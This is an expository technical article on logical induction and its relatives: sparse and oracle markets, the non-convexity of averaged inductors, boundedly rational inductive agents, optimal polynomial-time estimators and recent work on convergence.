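Days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on would be too close together for this proof. A polynomial limit on day 2ⁿ allows about 2^(kn) steps for some fixed k, which is less than 2^(n²) once n is greater than k.

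The converse of the theorem is false. If a sparse market withstands exponential-time traders, filling in its missing days with prices that alternate between $0 and $1 produces a full market whose prices do not converge. But any market that withstands exponential-time traders also withstands polynomial-time traders on the same days, because every polynomial-time trader is also an exponential-time trader.

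Reading a market sparsely saves no computation. The sparse market's tenth price list is the original market's list for day 2¹⁰²⁴, a 309-digit number. Garrabrant suggests combining the result with a "universal inductor", a single market whose prices, when conditioned on a particular theory, form an inductor for that theory. Reading the same market on sparse days would then also give inductors for larger classes of traders.

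### The average of two inductors

Sam Eisenstat asked whether the average of two logical inductors over the same deductive process is always a logical inductor. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* gives a counterexample that combines an ordinary inductor with one built to withstand slower traders.

Let P be any logical inductor over Peano arithmetic. As before, χ_n is true exactly when P_n(χ_n), its price in this market on day n, is below 1/2. Let f(n) be the time it takes to compute that price. We can build a second market, P′, using LIA's method but listing all traders whose running time is polynomial in f(n). These include all the polynomial-time traders, so P′ is also a logical inductor.

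Traders in P′ have enough time to run P's program and find out whether χ_n is true. They would exploit P′ unless its price for χ_n on day n approached $1 when χ_n is true and $0 when it is false. This creates no paradox, because χ_n refers to its price in P, so its price in P′ doesn't affect whether it is true. In P, the price still has to approach 50 cents.

| χ_n | Price in P | Price in P′ | Average | Profitable trade | Gain |
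|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | About 50 cents | About $1 | About 75 cents | Buy | About 25 cents |
| False | About 50 cents | About $0 | About 25 cents | Sell | About 25 cents |

An efficient trader could profit from a market that charged the average price. The price would reveal the answer, so the trader would not have to run P's program. It can order max(−1, min(1, 10 × (q − 1/2))) shares, where q is the average price, wait for them to settle, and repeat. Under this formula, it buys a full share at 75 cents and sells a full share at 25 cents. After finitely many days, every trade earns about 25 cents, so the trader exploits the average market.

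Giving one market much more weight does not help. If P counts for 1% and P′ for 99%, the mixed price is about 99.5 cents for true sentences and half a cent for false ones. The trader gains only half a cent per share, but it can keep making such trades forever.

This counterexample needs two inductors of very different strengths. A commenter on the post asked whether averages might still be logical inductors if the traders in each market could see the other market's prices.

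Eisenstat also asked whether the limiting prices of logical inductors form a convex set, meaning that every weighted average of two inductors' limiting prices is also the limiting prices of some inductor. The answer in *SamEisenstat comments on The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* is no. Each inductor is a program, so one can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. But if two inductors have different limiting prices for some sentence, each weight between 0 and 1 gives a different average, and there are too many weights to number, so some of these averages are not the limiting prices of any inductor. This argument doesn't settle whether the same is true when the weights must be rational or computable.

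### Traders with no time limit

No computable market can withstand every computable trader, so removing the time limit requires an uncomputable market. In a 2021 forum discussion, one participant mentioned uncomputable versions of logical induction, and another wondered whether they would be trivial. A trader with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can always determine whether a program will stop, could tell whether any sentence is provable, refutable or neither, so prices might reach their final values in one step.

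The reply was that traders without a time limit must still be computable, so they have no oracle. Even an all-knowing trader would not fix every price at once, because the criterion forbids only unlimited profit from a limited budget. No market could prevent every trader from making any profit.

If the market has the oracle instead, it can withstand every computable trader, as explained earlier. It uses LIA's method but replaces the orders of machines that never halt. On day n, the market queries the oracle about only the first n machines and runs only those that halt, so the rest of LIA needs no change.

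A computable trader can no longer win by running the market's program, because that program uses an oracle. If traders had the same oracle, one of them could calculate the prices and the market would fail again. The market would then need a stronger oracle, one that could decide whether programs using the first oracle halt.

The oracle market would learn whether far more claims are true on time than an ordinary logical inductor would. For the claims that the digit of π in position Ack(n,n) is a 7, a computable trader can calculate each digit, however long it takes, and buy or sell accordingly. The price of the nth claim on day n must therefore approach $1 if the claim is true and $0 if it is false. Traders could exploit a price that stayed near 10 cents, as it may in an ordinary inductor if the digits look random. Without a time limit on traders, uncertainty likewise disappears in the limit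 for any computable sequence of sentences that the theory can decide.

Another participant objected that the criterion seems too strict. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* shows that a trader can exploit any prices that never change, even if they are the limiting prices of a logical inductor. In the world where this trader does well, its net worth is −$1 most of the time and occasionally jumps to a large value. That counts as exploitation because the definition requires only that the values have no upper bound. One proposed change would require the trader's net worth to tend to infinity.

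A participant replied that unpublished work, mostly by Eisenstat, had produced a weaker criterion that allows constant prices. As the participant remembered the result, any method that meets the weaker criterion for every deductive process also meets the original one. The weaker criterion would then admit new methods only if someone tailored them to a particular deductive process.

### Rational decisions for slightly more time

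A theory of practical reasoners would need to account more fully for the computation they use. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that logical induction gives no upper bounds on what a bounded reasoner can do, and no effective estimates of how much computation it needs for particular tasks.

A method that uses less computation does not have to look like a market, but if it meets the logical induction criterion, it can always be described as one. *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* shows this by adding a trader who takes the opposite side of every trade. This trader would go broke only if the others gained without limit, which cannot happen if nobody can exploit the prices. The argument works no matter how the prices were computed, so it does not show that they require a lot of computation.

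*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) saves computation by requiring good decisions instead of prices for sentences. In each round, an agent chooses from a finite set of options, estimates that option's reward as a number between 0 and 1, and then receives the reward. A hypothesis is a rival method that recommends an option and promises a reward in each round.

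A boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the limit. Second, it must have a reason to reject a hypothesis. If a hypothesis infinitely often promises more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must test it infinitely often by taking the options it recommends. The hypothesis's record is the total reward from these tests minus the total it promised on them. This record must fall without bound over the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis. The second condition applies only to hypotheses in a chosen class, such as those that take at most a constant times t² steps in round t.

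In one example, the agent can receive a known amount x_t or bet on the binary digit of π in position 2^t, which pays 1 or 0. Assume that the agent's methods cannot predict these digits better than chance. One hypothesis always recommends the sure amount and promises exactly x_t. It keeps every promise, so the agent can't keep rejecting it. Another always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. The bet earns 0.5 on average, so this hypothesis's record improves by about 0.01 per test, and the agent can't keep rejecting it either. Other hypotheses can promise amounts ever closer to 0.5, so in the limit the agent's estimate must be at least the larger of 0.5 and x_t. Because the agent may not overestimate, it must also earn that much on average. It therefore learns to bet when x_t is below 0.5 and to take the sure amount when x_t is above 0.5, except in a vanishing share of rounds.

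The agent in the existence proof holds an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its current wealth if that is less. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and receives the reward. The agent uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, for example 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis i in round n, so that even one with a bad record is eventually tested again.

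Hypotheses can overpromise only by spending their allowances. In this example, all the allowances over a million rounds add up to less than 24, so the agent's average overestimate is less than 0.000024. Each hypothesis's total allowance still grows without limit. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, it can run too low on funds to win only because its losses on tests have used up this growing allowance, and those losses are the bad record that the criterion requires.

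This auction takes little more time than running the hypotheses. If each hypothesis takes at most a constant times g(t) steps in round t, Theorem 1 gives an agent that takes at most a constant times g(t) × q(t) steps. The function q can be almost any quickly computable function that grows to infinity, however slowly. For example, log₂ log₂ t is only about 5 in round one billion. The agent stays within this limit by admitting new hypotheses to the auction very slowly.

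The agent needs more time than the hypotheses it covers. Theorem 2 states that it can't run within a constant times g(t) steps if it covers all hypotheses with that limit and infinitely often has at least two options and an estimate below 1. Otherwise, one hypothesis could run the agent's program, recommend an option the agent will not choose, and promise a reward of 1. That promise would exceed the agent's estimate infinitely often, but the agent would never test it. This is a diagonal argument like the one for χ_n, but here the lower bound nearly matches the algorithm's running time.

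LIA has to find prices that remain suitable after traders respond to them. The auction only has to find the highest bid, because hypotheses do not respond to the agent's estimate in the same round. This helps explain why the auction needs less computation, but it does not give a faster way to find prices that no efficient trader can exploit.

The agent can still handle a problem that refers to its own choice. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.5, while the other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. The agent therefore gets 0 whenever it takes the second option. A hypothesis that recommends the first option and predicts a reward of 0.5 is always correct, so the agent learns to get 0.5 on average.

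### What the cheaper agent gives up

In Oesterheld and colleagues' theory, the agent sees its reward before the next round. In logical induction, the deductive process may take 2ⁿ days to settle φ_n, and the inductor can still learn to price it correctly on day n. In the example with digits of π, someone else has to compute the digit in position 2^t and give the agent its reward immediately. The agent's running time does not include this computation.

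The theory also has no counterpart to a coherent list of prices. An agent estimates only the reward of the option it takes, and the rewards of the other options need not exist. If it bets on "prg(n)=0", "prg(n)=1" and "prg(n)=2" in different rounds, the criterion does not directly require its three estimates to add up to 1. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified criterion could guarantee the kind of coherence that logical inductors have.

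Some protection against sure losses remains. If the agent can efficiently identify an option with a reward of at least L_t in each round t, its average reward will in the limit be at least the average of these amounts (Theorem 3). So if it can decline bets, it cannot keep losing a fixed average amount per round by accepting bad ones. The guarantee covers only averages, so the agent may still choose badly infinitely often, as long as such rounds become rare enough.

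A method can use little computation and still learn slowly. In the auction with allowances of 1/(n × i²), hypothesis 100 accumulates about 0.0014 from its allowance in a million rounds. The allowance alone would take about 10^4342 rounds to reach 1. The hypothesis may earn more by winning with smaller bids, but the criterion does not limit how long this takes.

Oesterheld and colleagues reject basing decisions on expected rewards calculated from a logical inductor's prices, because this requires judging what would have happened after actions the agent does not take. An agent that sometimes chose at random would get evidence about every action, but they don't want rationality to depend on randomness. They conjecture that one could build a BRIA from a logical inductor that randomizes in this way.

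### Estimates in polynomial time

A reasoner that needs to handle only one kind of question can run in polynomial time. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) begins with an example in which someone's friend bets that the number on a passing license plate, 7614829, is not prime. The person can check only small divisors and finds that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide it. They estimate a chance of a little over 20% that the number is prime, based on how common primes are among numbers of that size, and accept the bet at odds of 10 to 1. The estimate is reasonable even though the number is not prime (it equals 271 × 28,099).

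Kosoy considers questions drawn at random from a distribution for each size k. An estimator gives a probability for each question in time polynomial in k, and its error is the average squared difference between this probability and the correct answer (1 or 0). The estimator is optimal if no other polynomial-time estimator has a smaller error, apart from a difference that becomes negligible as k grows.

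For example, suppose a function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and no efficient program given only the output can guess a certain bit of the input better than chance. The optimal estimate of that bit under a polynomial time limit is then always 50%, with a squared error of 0.25, even though someone with unlimited time could find the bit exactly.

Optimal estimators behave much like probabilities. Under suitable conditions they are calibrated, and the estimates for two mutually exclusive answers add up to an optimal estimate that one of them is right. Estimates for independent questions multiply, where "independent" means that knowing one answer doesn't help an efficient program with the other.

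Kosoy gives two existence theorems for a particular definition of negligible error. Theorem 5.1 covers every problem of this form, but allows the estimator a short "advice" string for each size, which contains the best program up to a certain length that runs within the time limit. The estimator runs quickly, but there may be no way to compute the advice.

Theorem 5.2 removes this difficulty for problems where a program can efficiently generate random questions along with their answers, or with estimates of the answers that are right on average. The estimator generates a set of solved questions, tries every program up to length l on them, and uses the one with the smallest squared error. If l is 20, it tries about two million programs on 20⁴ = 160,000 questions. The number of programs grows polynomially because l grows logarithmically.

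The diagonal argument does not rule out these fast estimators because each problem can have its own estimator. Given a polynomial-time estimator, one could ask questions whose answers are the opposite of those to which it assigns high probability. A second estimator could run the first, reverse its answers and be right every time, still in polynomial time. A logical inductor has to assign probabilities to such questions about its own program itself, without using a second program to answer them.

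Kosoy's theory has no single system of prices for all sentences, so it lacks the guarantees about an inductor's own present and future prices. It also requires a distribution over questions. The theory suits questions that a known finite computation can settle, such as whether a number is prime, and Kosoy doubts that statements without such a check always have meaningful probabilities. However, the estimator is competitive with other efficient methods at every large enough problem size, while a logical inductor needs more than polynomial time to price some of its sentences.

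### Later work on speed and convergence

Restricting the language can reduce the computation needed to combine logic with probability. Ge et al. (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes*, limit how deeply sentences can nest phrases such as "for every" and "there is". Their method looks for algebraic proofs that no probability distribution can satisfy a given set of constraints. If these proofs have a fixed maximum degree, the method runs in polynomial time, even when the number of objects is unknown or infinite.

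The method produces bounds instead of prices. For example, if one statement has a probability of 60% and another 70%, the probability that both are true must be between 30% and 60%. The method finds the tightest bounds that proofs of the permitted degree and size can establish. These bounds hold immediately, with no period of learning, but the method does not learn from past cases which value within them to expect.

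*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) also departs from learning by experience. It studies estimates of mathematical quantities based on heuristic arguments, which may support a value without proving it. The paper contrasts this deductive approach with logical induction, which gives more influence to methods that have done well so far.

In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues suggested a more direct experiment, in which one chooses a limited subject and a set of very fast traders, then uses a standard approximation method such as gradient descent to find nearly stable prices. They left open whether these prices would respect logical patterns in practice. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) applies a related idea to language models. Its training objective uses Dutch books found by bettors with limited resources, including an adversary that also learns. Even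 if the adversary finds no profitable set of bets, some polynomial-time trader might still find one.

If a program of k bits produces a whole sequence, Solomonoff's method of predicting bits has a total error over the whole sequence of at most k × ln 2 plus a constant, where the error on each bit is 1 minus the probability given to the correct value. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) adds to work on convergence rates by proving upper bounds for sequences in which a computable pattern fixes only some of the bits, for example when every even-numbered bit repeats the one before it.

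Such a bound limits the total error but doesn't show when the last large mistake occurs. It also applies to a method that no program can carry out exactly, so it gives no convergence rate for logical inductors. The earlier result still rules out any computable general rule for how long to wait before trusting a logical inductor's price for a theorem.

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, examine another possible shortcut, assigning final probabilities to arithmetical sentences directly. They show that several natural ways to do this give probabilities that no formula of arithmetic can define, and therefore no program can compute. The most natural weaker version gives probabilities that are definable in arithmetic but still not computable.

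The limiting prices of a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic are also definable in arithmetic, as limits of prices that a program computes, but they are not computable. If a program could calculate every limiting price to within 25 cents, it could accept every theorem and reject every refutable sentence by answering "yes" only when its result was above 50 cents. No program can do this, so no method can save computation by skipping the daily prices and computing their limits directly.
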